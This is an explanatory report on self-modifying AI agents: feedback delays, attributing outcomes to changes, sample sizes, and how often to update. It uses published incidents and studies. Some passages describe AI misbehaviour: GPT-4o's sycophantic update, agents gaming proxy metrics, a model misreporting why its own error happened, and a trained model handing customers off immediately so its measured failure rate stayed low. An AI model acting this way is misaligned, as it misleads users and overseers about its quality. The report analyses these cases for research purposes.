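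However, the prompt told the agents to follow the suggestions, so the experiment largely imposed the equation on them. It shows that language models pass on delayed corrections without smoothing them, but not that they respond this way to ordinary feedback. Itkin also ran a more natural experiment with 400 factual questions, in which another language model checked the agents' answers and commented on those from either the current round or five rounds earlier. That experiment did not establish whether the delay made the answers more or less variable, mainly because the agents often declined to answer.

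### Minimum waiting times

Control engineers call a minimum time between switches a *dwell time*. It matters because a switch can cause a temporary disturbance even when both the old and the new settings work well. For example, when the refund agent changes its instructions, some conversations are half finished, and notes in its memory still describe the old procedure. If another change comes before this disturbance fades, the two disturbances add up.

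Suppose each switch can at most double the remaining disturbance, and a fifth of the disturbance fades each day. After $n$ days the disturbance is at most $2 \times 0.8^n$ times its size before the switch. This factor is still slightly above 1 after three days but falls to 0.82 after four, so a dwell time of four days keeps disturbances from building up. If an outcome takes longer than that to become measurable, the agent has to wait until it can be measured.

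*PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) compares several rules for when an agent should edit its prompt. One rule saves the old prompt, keeps each edit for a set number of observations, and restores the old prompt if errors have risen by more than a threshold. In one test, the agent had to learn which numbers were red and which were blue, while the colors swapped three times in 120 steps and 10% of the feedback was wrong. Over five runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, this rule gave 83% accuracy with about 7 calls to the editor. Editing after each reported error, when the agent was allowed to edit, gave 90% accuracy with about 20 calls. Waiting for errors to accumulate before editing also gave 90%, with 10 calls.

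The feedback in Xu's tests arrives immediately, so they measure how much a dwell time hurts performance but not how much it helps when results are late. It hurt considerably when the agent had to follow a number that moved smoothly up and down. Editing every 15 steps did no better than never editing. The rule that held each edit and could restore the old prompt did much better with about 20 edits, but its error was still more than a third larger than those of the two more responsive rules. Xu leaves limits on the size of each edit to future work.

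### Loops inside loops

Many agents have more than one feedback loop. The answer-length agent might adjust its answers towards a target of 400 words every night, while a second process changes that target based on customer satisfaction. If the nightly loop needs six nights to reach a new target, satisfaction on the first night is a poor measure of how well that target works. A second process that also runs nightly will respond as if its last change were too small and move the target again, so the target will keep changing before the answers can reach it.

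In the model, the inner loop's settling time becomes part of the outer loop's delay. A nightly outer loop would have a $d$ of at least 6 and a limit of about 0.24. If the outer loop runs every two weeks, the inner loop has settled long before each decision and can be treated as finished. The outer loop should therefore run clearly slower than the inner one, with enough time between decisions for the inner loop to settle and for the outcome of the outer loop's last change to arrive.

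Larsen and Moghaddam propose such a separation for companies, in which agents adjust individual actions within seconds, revise their playbooks over days, and change policies over weeks or months. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) adds the condition that the outer loop changes the agent's structure only after sustained signs that the inner loop can't solve the problem. Some agents already have two update speeds. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), MetaSkill-Evolve makes quick updates to its skills and slow updates to the procedure for changing them.

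### Simulated agents and a late alarm

In Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, the delay lies between a population of agents and an authority that punishes some of them. At each step, 240 simulated agents choose between loyal, moderate and radical behavior. Radical behavior pays best but carries the highest cost if the authority punishes it, and the authority decides how readily to punish from an alarm level several steps old. Itkin compared three kinds of agent:

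- Fixed agents choose at random with probabilities that never change.
- Reactive agents respond to the latest alarm level and remember nothing.
- Q-learning agents keep a table of how well each action has paid off in each situation, so past punishments continue to influence them.

Itkin ran each combination 50 times and called a run a "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were radical at some point in its second half:

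| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" here means large swings. Even in runaway runs, the average share of radicals over the second half never exceeded 30%. Reactive agents turn radical whenever the alarm is low, and by the time the authority punishes them, they have already set off the next swing. With a delay of two steps, 90% of their runs were stable, but with a delay of three, 62% were runaways.

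Only the fixed agents were immune, because they are designed to ignore what they observe. A deployed system that never updates is also safe from overcorrection, but it can't improve. Runaways became more common as Itkin made the authority's response more abrupt, rising from 16% to 64% of runs with Q-learning agents and a delay of 15 steps. In the simplified equation behind the simulation, a sharper response also makes swings begin at a shorter delay.

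A single self-modifying agent has the same kind of loop, because it corrects itself using information that its own earlier changes have made outdated. Strong responses and long delays are therefore probably a bad combination there too. The percentages and the three-step threshold don't carry over, because they depend on the rewards, the network of agents and the cutoff that defines a runaway. For example, raising the cutoff from 30% to 50% radicals lowers the runaway rate of reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 100% to 64%.

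The advantage of memory is also less certain for a single agent. Without delay, all the reactive runs were stable, but only about 42% of the Q-learning runs were. Averaging over past results makes an agent less sensitive to each one, but it also relies on older information. The mean of the last ten nights reflects, on average, the agent as it was four or five nights before the latest report.

### Shortening the wait

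A measure that is available sooner allows larger corrections at the same update interval. If the refund shop uses same-day star ratings instead of returning customers, it has 600 ratings after three days and can deploy a change based on them after five. Four further changes go live during that wait, down from eleven, and the limit on correction size rises from 0.14 to 0.35.

Such an early stand-in, or *proxy*, is useful only if it moves with the outcome the shop cares about. A customer may give five stars for a friendly promise of a refund that never arrives. The shop can check whether earlier changes that raised ratings also reduced the number of customers who returned a week later. It has to repeat this check because an agent that adapts to a proxy may learn to raise the proxy without improving the outcome. The nested design suits this well, since the fast loop can use ratings while the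 slow loop checks them against returning customers.

Another approach is to predict the effect of a change before testing it. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecaster, the Improvement Dynamics Model, to HyperAgents, a system that rewrites both the part of itself that solves tasks and the part that writes the edits. The forecaster uses the proposed edit, the starting version's results and the history of earlier edits to estimate, for each coding task, the chances that the new version will solve it, fail it or not finish. If the predicted score is lower than the starting version's, the editing agent receives the forecast and may revise the edit once. The system then tests the new version regardless of the forecast.

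Xie and colleagues ran the system five times with the forecaster and five times without it, for 40 rounds each. They tested the best version from each run on 166 coding tasks not used in the editing. The original agent solved 16% of them. The median result was about 22% without the forecaster and about 30% with it.

Runs with the forecaster, however, used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Xie and colleagues also tracked the best score so far on the development tasks and averaged it over each run. The forecaster raised this average by 46% over the same number of rounds, but by only 11% for the same number of tokens. Much of the benefit may come from having the editing agent reconsider each draft. When it did so without a forecast, it did slightly worse than with the forecaster, but five runs are too few to rule out chance. In one case, an edit broke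 the program's syntax, and the forecaster predicted an 88% chance that the new version would fail to finish any task. The editing agent fixed the error, but an ordinary syntax check would also have caught it.

The system also uses each new version's results on ten of the 60 development tasks as a proxy for its results on all of them. A version attempts the other 50 only if it solves at least four of the ten. In the median run, 45% of versions passed with the forecaster and 5% without it. If the ten tasks were a random sample, a version that can solve 40% of all tasks would still fail the test 38% of the time.

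In a deployed agent, a forecast can prevent some bad changes and estimate the effect of changes whose results are still pending, but the real outcomes, which the forecaster needs in order to improve, take just as long to arrive. In Xie and colleagues' system, the editing agent proposes a new forecaster every five rounds, which replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five results better. On coding tasks, the new forecaster had the smaller prediction error in 19 of 28 comparisons. At the refund shop, where a change based on the previous result can go live only every twelve days, collecting five results would take two months, and checking the new forecaster would take another two.

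## Tracing an outcome to the change that caused it

*Attribution* means establishing which change, if any, caused an observed outcome. It becomes difficult when other changes go live before the result arrives, when outside conditions shift in the meantime, or when changes affect one another.

### Changes that overlap

Suppose an agent changes itself every five hours, the shortest interval Cursor reports for Composer, and the outcome that matters takes seven days to appear. Seven days is 168 hours, so about 33 further changes go live before anyone can judge the first one. After that, a result arrives every five hours, but each is for a version about 33 changes old. If the result is bad, removing the change may be hard, because later changes may depend on it and nobody has run the current version without it.

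Recording which version handled each conversation helps, because the refund shop could then group its customers by version and wait seven days for each group. But with 200 conversations a day, a version that lasts five hours handles only about 42. If 6% of conversations fail, that is two or three failures per version, and a change that doubled the failure rate would produce about five, a difference that could easily be chance. One version may also run at night and the next in the morning, when different people write in. And a customer who comes back within the week will probably get a later version, so the outcome depends on both.

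People, not self-modifying agents, made the changes behind the best-documented cases of this problem. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI introduced the faults in all the incidents that follow.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. The first complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests are spread over servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

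Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to show a random decline in quality. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and its engineers had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not at first link the jump to the change they had made that day. They released a fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

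A very similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding agent:

| Went live | Change | Anthropic fixed or reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default for how long the model reasons | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity, which a bug repeated at every later turn | 10 April |
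| 16 April | An instruction to keep answers short | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce, so they took more than a week to find its cause. The instruction to keep answers short went live on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. For anyone who switched to that model, comparing the weeks before and after would have mixed the effects of the instruction and the model.

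A fault can also carry into the next version when the development of two versions overlaps. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' overuse of words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward signal, a score used in training to favor some answers over others. The words became rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired a "Nerdy" personality option in March 2026, and the company also removed the signal. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports. The words became more common again in that model, which had never offered the Nerdy personality.

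### When the world shifts

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of a change with the effects of everything else that happened at the same time. If a courier firm goes on strike the day after the refund agent changes its instructions, the comparison attributes the resulting rise in complaints to the new instructions.

In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had become worse around the launch of a new model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the search for a cause. The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on for some users), reviewed over 100 code changes a second time, and reran tests on every version since 0.40. They also fitted statistical models that related user retention to the software version, hardware, time of day and other features of each request.

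The team found several small faults but no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more external tools to Codex, and a growing share of sessions had run so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowers the quality of later work. Part of the decline may therefore have come from how people used the product. But the effects of usage are hard to separate from those of OpenAI's own changes, because the team believes the summary feature encouraged some of the shift in use.

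### When changes interact

Suppose edits A and B each raise the refund shop's satisfaction rate from 80% to 82% when made alone, but lower it to 77% when made together. A team that tested each edit separately would approve both.

Something like this may have happened to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update after which the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

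The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI presents the interaction between the changes as an early assessment, and it can't be the whole explanation. Staff had tested the combined version as well as its parts. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small live comparison seemed to like the combined version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Testing every combination of the changes with the same measures would also have missed the fault.

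Restoring the old version ended most of the harm before anyone knew which change was responsible. This is a great advantage of rollback, although some effects of a change can remain after it is undone. Restoring the old version also removed any good edits in the update.

One change can also hide the effect of another. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. According to Anthropic, the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a different operation, which then began to affect answers. Reviewing the August fix alone would probably not have revealed the problem, because the fix was a sensible correction of a real error.

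### Why rare releases don't restore attribution

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, most results of one update arrive before the next. But OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one new version. As with the refund shop's bundle of 28 edits, comparing the new version with the old one can't separate the effects of the individual adjustments.

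In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open coding agent, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks, using the same language model each time. The share of tasks solved did not rise significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Users who notice such declines usually blame the model, but it could not have caused this one because it stayed the same.

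The experiment separates the harness's effect from the model's very well, but it can trace each result only to a whole release. Ben Sghaier and colleagues therefore also compared the contents of the releases. Those with more new features tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.44). Worse results most often accompanied changes to the code that manages the model's context or communicates with the model. With only 35 releases, these correlations can suggest where to look first, but they can't show that a particular edit caused a result.

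An agent that releases one edit a month has a good chance of learning what that edit did if enough users try it.

### How many cases a comparison takes

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group to compare two versions:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average failure rate of the two versions and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. With this many cases, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$ and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 16 is $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, rounded, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the 5% and 80% chances, respectively.

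To detect a fall in failures from 6% to 5%, $p$ is 0.055 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The rule gives $16 \times 0.055 \times 0.945 / 0.0001$, or about 8,300 cases per group and 16,600 in all. If each outcome takes a further seven days to appear, the comparison takes this long:

| Conversations a day | Days to collect 16,600 | Days until the result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 15 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 8 |
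| 80,000 | 5 hours | 7 |

An agent that changes every five hours would need about 80,000 conversations a day to collect enough cases for each version. Even with that much traffic, 33 further changes would go live before the first results arrived, because more traffic doesn't make customers return any sooner. For the small refund shop, low traffic is the main obstacle.

A small deployment can learn a lot about drastic changes but almost nothing about fine adjustments, because detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many cases. Detecting a fall from 6% to 5.5% takes almost 35,000 cases per group. Detecting a fall from 6% to 3% takes only about 760, which the refund shop could collect in eight days. The shop waited for 600 conversations before judging a change. If it compares them with 600 others, it can detect a difference of about 6.5 percentage points around a satisfaction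 rate of 80%.

Under the rule, if two releases of Qwen Code each solved about half of the 50 tasks, their solve rates would have to differ by 28 percentage points for the difference to be reliably detectable. That threshold is somewhat too high, since both releases attempted the same tasks and a paired comparison is more sensitive. But the lack of a trend across all 35 releases is much better evidence than a comparison of any two consecutive releases.

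The rule also assumes a single test planned in advance, so an agent that keeps testing new candidate changes needs a stricter rule for committing them.

### Ways to separate changes, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make one change at a time, so the shop commits change A and changes nothing else until the result is in. If it wants to detect one-point differences, each change takes 90 days plus two to decide, test and deploy, so the shop can make about four changes a year. This doesn't solve the problem of the courier strike, because the shop is still comparing one season with another.

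A randomised comparison solves this. The shop assigns each customer at random to the incumbent or the candidate during the same days, so a strike affects both groups equally. It should assign customers rather than single conversations, so that someone who returns on Thursday gets the same version as on Monday. Half of the customers get the worse version until the test ends, and the shop has to keep both versions working. If the agent modifies itself, the shop also has to keep the two versions' memories separate. If the incumbent can read notes that the candidate wrote, the two versions become more alike and the measured difference shrinks.

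A *holdback* is a share of users or tasks kept on an older version for comparison. The shop might leave 10% of its customers on the version of 1 June while the rest receive a new version every night. By autumn, the comparison shows the combined effect of all the changes since June. It can reveal a decline too slow to detect in any nightly test, but it can't identify the change responsible. Because the groups are unequal, a 10% holdback also needs about 46,000 conversations in all, instead of 16,600, to reach the same precision as before. Collecting them would take the small shop 230 days. The customers in the holdback get none of the improvements made during that time, including fixes for known faults.

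Factorial designs test several edits at once. With three edits, the shop switches each one on or off at random for each customer, so customers fall into eight groups. Half the customers have edit A, and on average they have B and C as often as the other half. The shop can therefore use the same 16,600 conversations for all three comparisons, while three separate tests would need about 50,000.

This design can also detect interactions between edits. If the effect of A is one point larger when B is on than when B is off, detecting that difference takes roughly 66,000 conversations, about four times as many as detecting a one-point effect of A itself. All eight combinations also have to be safe to use. Ten edits would produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody would have examined most of them. Edits that contradict each other can't be included in the same design.

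The shop can look for the cause of a failure without experimenting on customers by replaying a stored conversation that went wrong. It replaces one component, such as the model, the instructions or a tool, and keeps the rest as it was. Replay reveals only the faults that the tests can detect. During its 2026 investigation, Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's instructions to measure the effect of each. Weeks of internal testing before the launch had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop from the line about short answers. Anthropic then removed that line.

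If one of 33 changes caused a clear failure, the shop can restore the version from halfway through the sequence, check whether the failure persists, and keep halving the remaining range. This finds the change in at most six steps. The method works well for a refund tool that always returns an error. But if a fault only raises the failure rate from 5% to 6%, each step takes thousands of replays, because the language model answers differently each time. Removing edits one at a time can also mislead. If two edits each cause the same fault, the fault remains when either one is removed, so the shop would wrongly rule out both.

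Conversations are especially hard to replay. Once the new version says something different, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits, and another program has to simulate the customer. Refunds have to go to a simulated payment system. The result depends on how closely the simulation resembles real customers and orders.

### Attribution in a live customer-service agent

The food-delivery company Meituan combines several of these remedies. *CARE* describes how the company set out to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its customer service in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. The replacement is Meituan's own smaller model, which has 31 billion parameters and learns from its failures after deployment.

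An outside language model inspects the new model's conversations around the clock, and an independent reviewer checks each suspected failure. Neither sees which version handled the conversation, so a version's reputation can't influence the judgment. Each confirmed failure then goes to an attribution stage, which collects the full conversation, the tool results, the written policy in force and any recent changes to it. The stage assigns a cause, and the cause determines what happens next:

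| Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The model made a wrong decision | The case becomes training material |
| The policy or instructions were wrong or unclear | Staff revise them |
| A tool or another part of the harness failed | Engineers repair it |
| The inspection was mistaken | The team corrects the inspector and discards the verdict |
| The infrastructure failed, for example through a timeout | Engineers repair it, and the case doesn't count for or against quality |

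Where feasible, the stage replays the case and varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately. A policy revision doesn't necessarily cause the failures that follow it. If the stage can't isolate a cause, it labels the case as having several causes or an unknown one and keeps it out of training, because a model that trains on failures from a broken tool may learn a workaround that will be wrong once engineers repair the tool.

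It can be hard to tell whether the model or the software around it caused a failure. In one case, a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for desserts from one restaurant and heard nothing. The agent looked up an older order from another restaurant. The customer corrected it, but the next order card showed the old order again. The agent should have asked which order the customer meant, but the lookup tool had also kept returning the old order's number, so both may have been at fault. In such cases the team looks for the earliest error. If a tool failed before the model made its mistake, the team sends the case to the engineers, because the model was already working from false information.

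For the model's own errors, the outside model writes a corrected version of the first wrong decision, and another check verifies it. The model then attempts that decision again, with a frozen copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the correction acting as its teacher. The fifth iteration used only 280 such corrections. Tracing a failure to the right decision does not guarantee a good update. When the team trained on the same corrections with a common method that rewards the better of two answers, the model began handing customers to human staff in its first reply and completed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Its rate of confirmed failures was still only 1.88%, because it had few chances to make mistakes in conversations that ended immediately.

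A candidate must at least match the current version on a score that combines simulated cases with an inspection of the resulting conversations. It then has to hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person has to approve each release. Six versions went live between July and October 2026:

| Version | Live from | Days after the previous version | Confirmed failures | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
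|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 July | – | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| 1 | 11 August | 12 | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| 2 | 18 August | 7 | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| 3 | 27 August | 9 | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| 4 | 10 September | 14 | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| 5 | 5 October | 25 | 1.97% | +1.7 points |

The failure rates come from one fixed set of 559 simulated cases, so the number of confirmed failures fell from about 36 to 11. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole decline, but the evidence that any single iteration changed the rate is much weaker. At these failure rates, the sample-size rule requires a difference of about 3.3 percentage points with 559 cases, and no iteration changed the rate by more than 2.2. The rate hardly changed between versions 1 and 4. The team also chose version 5 from four variants it had scored on these same cases, so luck may account for part of the last drop.

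The first update failed less often in simulation than the initial version did, but real customers rated it further below GPT-5.4. Few customers left ratings in that period, so the drop may be due to chance. The last two versions' small leads over GPT-5.4 are also well within the range of chance, so the evidence supports parity with GPT-5.4 but not an advantage.

GPT-5.4 served other customers during the same weeks, so it acted as a control. Engineers kept repairing the harness between versions, and each repair reached both models at the same time. The trend in failures from one version to the next therefore reflects both training and repairs. Comparing each version with GPT-5.4 in the same period isolates the effect of training much better, although a repair could still have helped one model more than the other.

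*CARE* doesn't report how often its attribution stage identifies the right cause, and none of its experiments runs the same loop without that stage. This is the largest gap in the evidence. The stage is a sensible precaution, but nobody yet knows how much of the improvement it produced.

### Whether agents find the faulty step

An agent that modifies itself usually has to work out what caused a failure from whatever record it has. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of record helps. A coding agent wrote a program for a simulated robot, received a report on its attempts and revised the program over two rounds. Some reports gave only the outcome of the whole attempt. Others gave the outcome of every movement, or of every skill (a step with a purpose, such as locating or grasping an object).

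| Report | Success on new cases, five tasks | Hanging up a tool | Packing syringes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole attempt | 25% | 7% | 90% |
| Every movement | 36% | 45% | 55% |
| Every skill | 52% | 90% | 50% |

When the robot had to hang up a wrench, it missed at the end of the attempt. When the agent received a report on the whole attempt, it repeatedly rewrote the final reaching movement. The error lay much earlier, in the estimate of where the ring on the wrench was. A report on each movement does not directly cover that estimate, because locating the ring involves no movement. The report on each skill showed the error.

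The advantage depends on the task. In packing syringes, the least detailed report did best by a wide margin, so the averages over five tasks hide a lot of variation. Models also differ in how well they use the same kind of evidence. In a separate comparison with full reports, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 all began with success rates of 43% to 45%. After two rounds, Opus 5 had reached 74% and Fable 5.1 64%, while GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5 were still below 50%.

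Sometimes an agent fails a task because the test is defective. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, audited 74 tasks that agents often failed in Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool use. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and Hu also found good evidence of an agent error in only 35. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so these proportions don't describe the whole benchmark. But an agent that revised its instructions after each of these failures would often have been adapting to a defective test.

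*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines whether the failure an agent is shown influences its next edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that builds new coding agents by editing earlier ones, usually picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random and bases the next edit on it. If the edit responds to that failure, it should fix the chosen task more often than the agent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, the system fixed the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time. This difference could be due to chance, but the study would almost certainly have detected a ten-percentage-point advantage for the chosen task.

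This doesn't make the edits useless, since the system prompts for general improvements, which may fix any failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A simulation of the system used random edits that on average neither helped nor harmed. By keeping the lucky ones, it typically reached a top score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that a system has correctly diagnosed its failures.

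In controlled experiments with small models that revised their own instructions, feedback had some effect. Qwen3-4B fixed a failed question 20 percentage points more often when it had seen that failure than when it had seen a different failure of the same kind. The advantage was 7 points for Phi-4-mini, which could be chance, and an agent that revised its own helper code showed no advantage.

Fixing the failure often made other results worse. In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-4B started from sound instructions and fixed 52% of the failures it had seen and 27% of those it had not. But its overall score fell by 19 points on average, mostly because it had rewritten the line that governed the length and format of its answers. When He prevented the model from changing that line in a later experiment, the loss almost disappeared.

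He also planted a bad rule in the instructions, which required the model to write counts in words. The model then answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In 12 cases the model saw such a failure and had to explain it. It mentioned the rule in seven explanations, but in six of those it claimed that it had failed to follow the rule, when following it had caused the error. None of the 12 revisions removed the problem, and two made the rule stricter.

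## How much experience to gather before each change

An agent that revises itself after a single failure can easily blame the wrong part. If it waits for twenty failures, it can look for faults that recur, but it has more to read and leaves known faults in place for longer. *SkillOpt* (2026), which describes a system that revises written skills, says that completing a small batch of tasks before each update allows quick but noisy updates, while a larger batch reveals more recurring patterns.

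### Four batch sizes

Zheng and colleagues varied the batch size in SEAGym using AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), a method that rewrites an agent's harness, including its tools and control code. The agent ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and worked through 80 training tasks five times. The tasks were a mix of command-line jobs and expert-level exam questions in mathematics and physics. AHE updated the harness after every 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks, and the agent then attempted 55 test tasks that it had not trained on:

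| Tasks per update | Updates | Test tasks solved, before and after | Change in points | Tokens of analysis per update | Tokens of analysis per training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 38.2%, 23.6% | −14.5 | 3.1 million | 310,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0%, 49.1% | +9.1 | 3.9 million | 200,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 41.8%, 43.6% | +1.8 | 3.4 million | 80,000 |
| 80 | 5 | 41.8%, 25.5% | −16.4 | 3.6 million | 40,000 |

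Zheng and colleagues conclude that batches of 20 tasks gave the best balance. With 10, an update could rest on very little evidence. In one batch, nine tasks crashed and only one failed in an informative way, so AHE based a general rule about when to abandon an approach on a single chess-programming task. With 80, AHE had to interpret eight times as many records as with 10, using about the same amount of analysis. In its last update of that run, AHE correctly identified that 25 of 29 failed exam answers had bypassed a check, but several unrelated tasks in the same batch had also stopped working, and no updates remained to repair them.

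### The collapse in the best run

The run with 20 tasks per update came close to being the worst of the four. Zheng and colleagues ran saved versions of the agent on all 80 training tasks again. The original agent solved 34. The versions saved after the first three passes solved 38, 37 and 42, but the one saved after the fourth solved only 6.

Program errors, rather than a loss of ability, ended 66 of the 80 attempts. The agent's harness inserts reminders into the model's conversation, and AHE had written these in a format that another part of the software rejected. Update 19 corrected part of the format and update 20, the last of the run, corrected the rest. The final agent solved 43 tasks, including 13 that the original had failed, but it failed 4 that the original had solved.

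The other three runs broke in similar ways. In the run with 10 tasks per update, every task in the last batch failed before it began because AHE had added a setting that the code did not accept. In the 40-task run, a misnamed setting stopped all 40 tasks in the last batch, and most of the final update went to repairing it. The 80-task run ended with a faulty version, and when Zheng and colleagues continued from that version, 26 of the next 80 attempts ended in errors.

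The final scores therefore depend heavily on whether a run ended before or after a repair. If all four runs had ended after the fourth pass, 20 tasks per update might have looked like a very poor choice. At any batch size, trying each new version on a few tasks before committing it would have caught the faults that stopped every task.

### What the comparison can support

Across the four runs, the unchanged starting agent solved 13 to 15 of the 35 validation tasks (37.1% to 42.9%) and 21 to 23 of the 55 test tasks. The gain with 40 tasks per update is one test task, so it could easily be noise. The gain with 20 tasks per update is five test tasks, and the two losses are eight and nine. These changes are larger than this variation would normally produce.

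That makes it likely that the final agents differed, but it doesn't show that batch size was the reason. Zheng and colleagues list only one training run for each batch size, apart from the continuation. They also ran AHE with 20 tasks per update in other conditions, and two of those runs ended badly. One trained only on exam questions, improved for three passes, and finished with an agent that solved nothing. The other used the model GLM-5.1 and finished 31.4 points below its starting validation score. Neither run exactly repeats the main one, but they show that a batch size of 20 doesn't prevent collapse.

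Even with many repeats, the design could not isolate the effect of batch size. Each run covered the same 400 task attempts, so larger batches also meant fewer updates and less analysis of each attempt. With fewer updates, an agent has fewer chances to break something or repair it.

In *SkillGrad*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) had their system revise a written skill ten times and varied how many tasks it used for each revision. Scores were 70.0% with two tasks, 72.5% with four and 70.8% with six. The number of tasks per revision made little difference within this narrow range.

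In *Combee*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that keeps a playbook of notes on how to use simulated everyday apps. The agent scored 65.4% when it updated the playbook after every 10 tasks, but only 55.7% when it updated after every 40. When they kept the batch at 40 but had the agent combine its lessons in small groups first, and included each lesson twice, the score rose to 65.8%. Since the agent still updated only once every 40 tasks, most of the loss seems to have come from how it condensed the evidence. When it had to combine many lessons at once, it kept generic reminders and dropped the details. On a set of finance calculations, going from one lesson per update to 100 cut the playbook from 264 entries to 21 and accuracy from 87.0% to 72.5%.

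*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) is the closest comparison to SEAGym because it also rewrites whole harnesses. It tested batches of 12 to 120 task records per update, drawn equally from two benchmarks. On new command-line tasks, scores rose by 6 to 10 points at every batch size. On the other benchmark, GAIA2, one run with batches of 24 finished below the starting agent. Three later runs with that batch size came close to the starting score, so a single run can make a batch size look harmful when it isn't.

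### Where frequency mattered little

Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, studied an agent that does household tasks in a text-based world and asks a second model for advice when it is unsure. They retrained the agent on its successes after every 5, 10, 20 or 30 of them. At its success rate, the most frequent schedule gives roughly 20 updates over the 134 tasks, and the least frequent gives three. The best schedule completed only about two more tasks than the worst.

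*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) updated an agent's weights while it was still working on a task, after every 1, 2, 5 or 10 steps. The paper finds that very frequent updates help less because the agent keeps training on nearly the same text. Updating every five steps did best, 4.7 points ahead of updating after every step, but the evidence for a difference is weak because the standard errors over three runs are 1.4 and 2.6 points.

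| Study | What changes | Experience per update | Success, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Temporary weights, which the system discards after each task | 1, 2, 5, 10 steps | 51.0%, 51.9%, 55.7%, 54.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Weights, retrained from the same base model each time | 5, 10, 20, 30 successes | 76.9%, 78.3%, 78.1%, 77.7% |
| Li and colleagues | A playbook of notes | 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 tasks | 58.1%, 63.7%, 65.4%, 58.1%, 55.7% |
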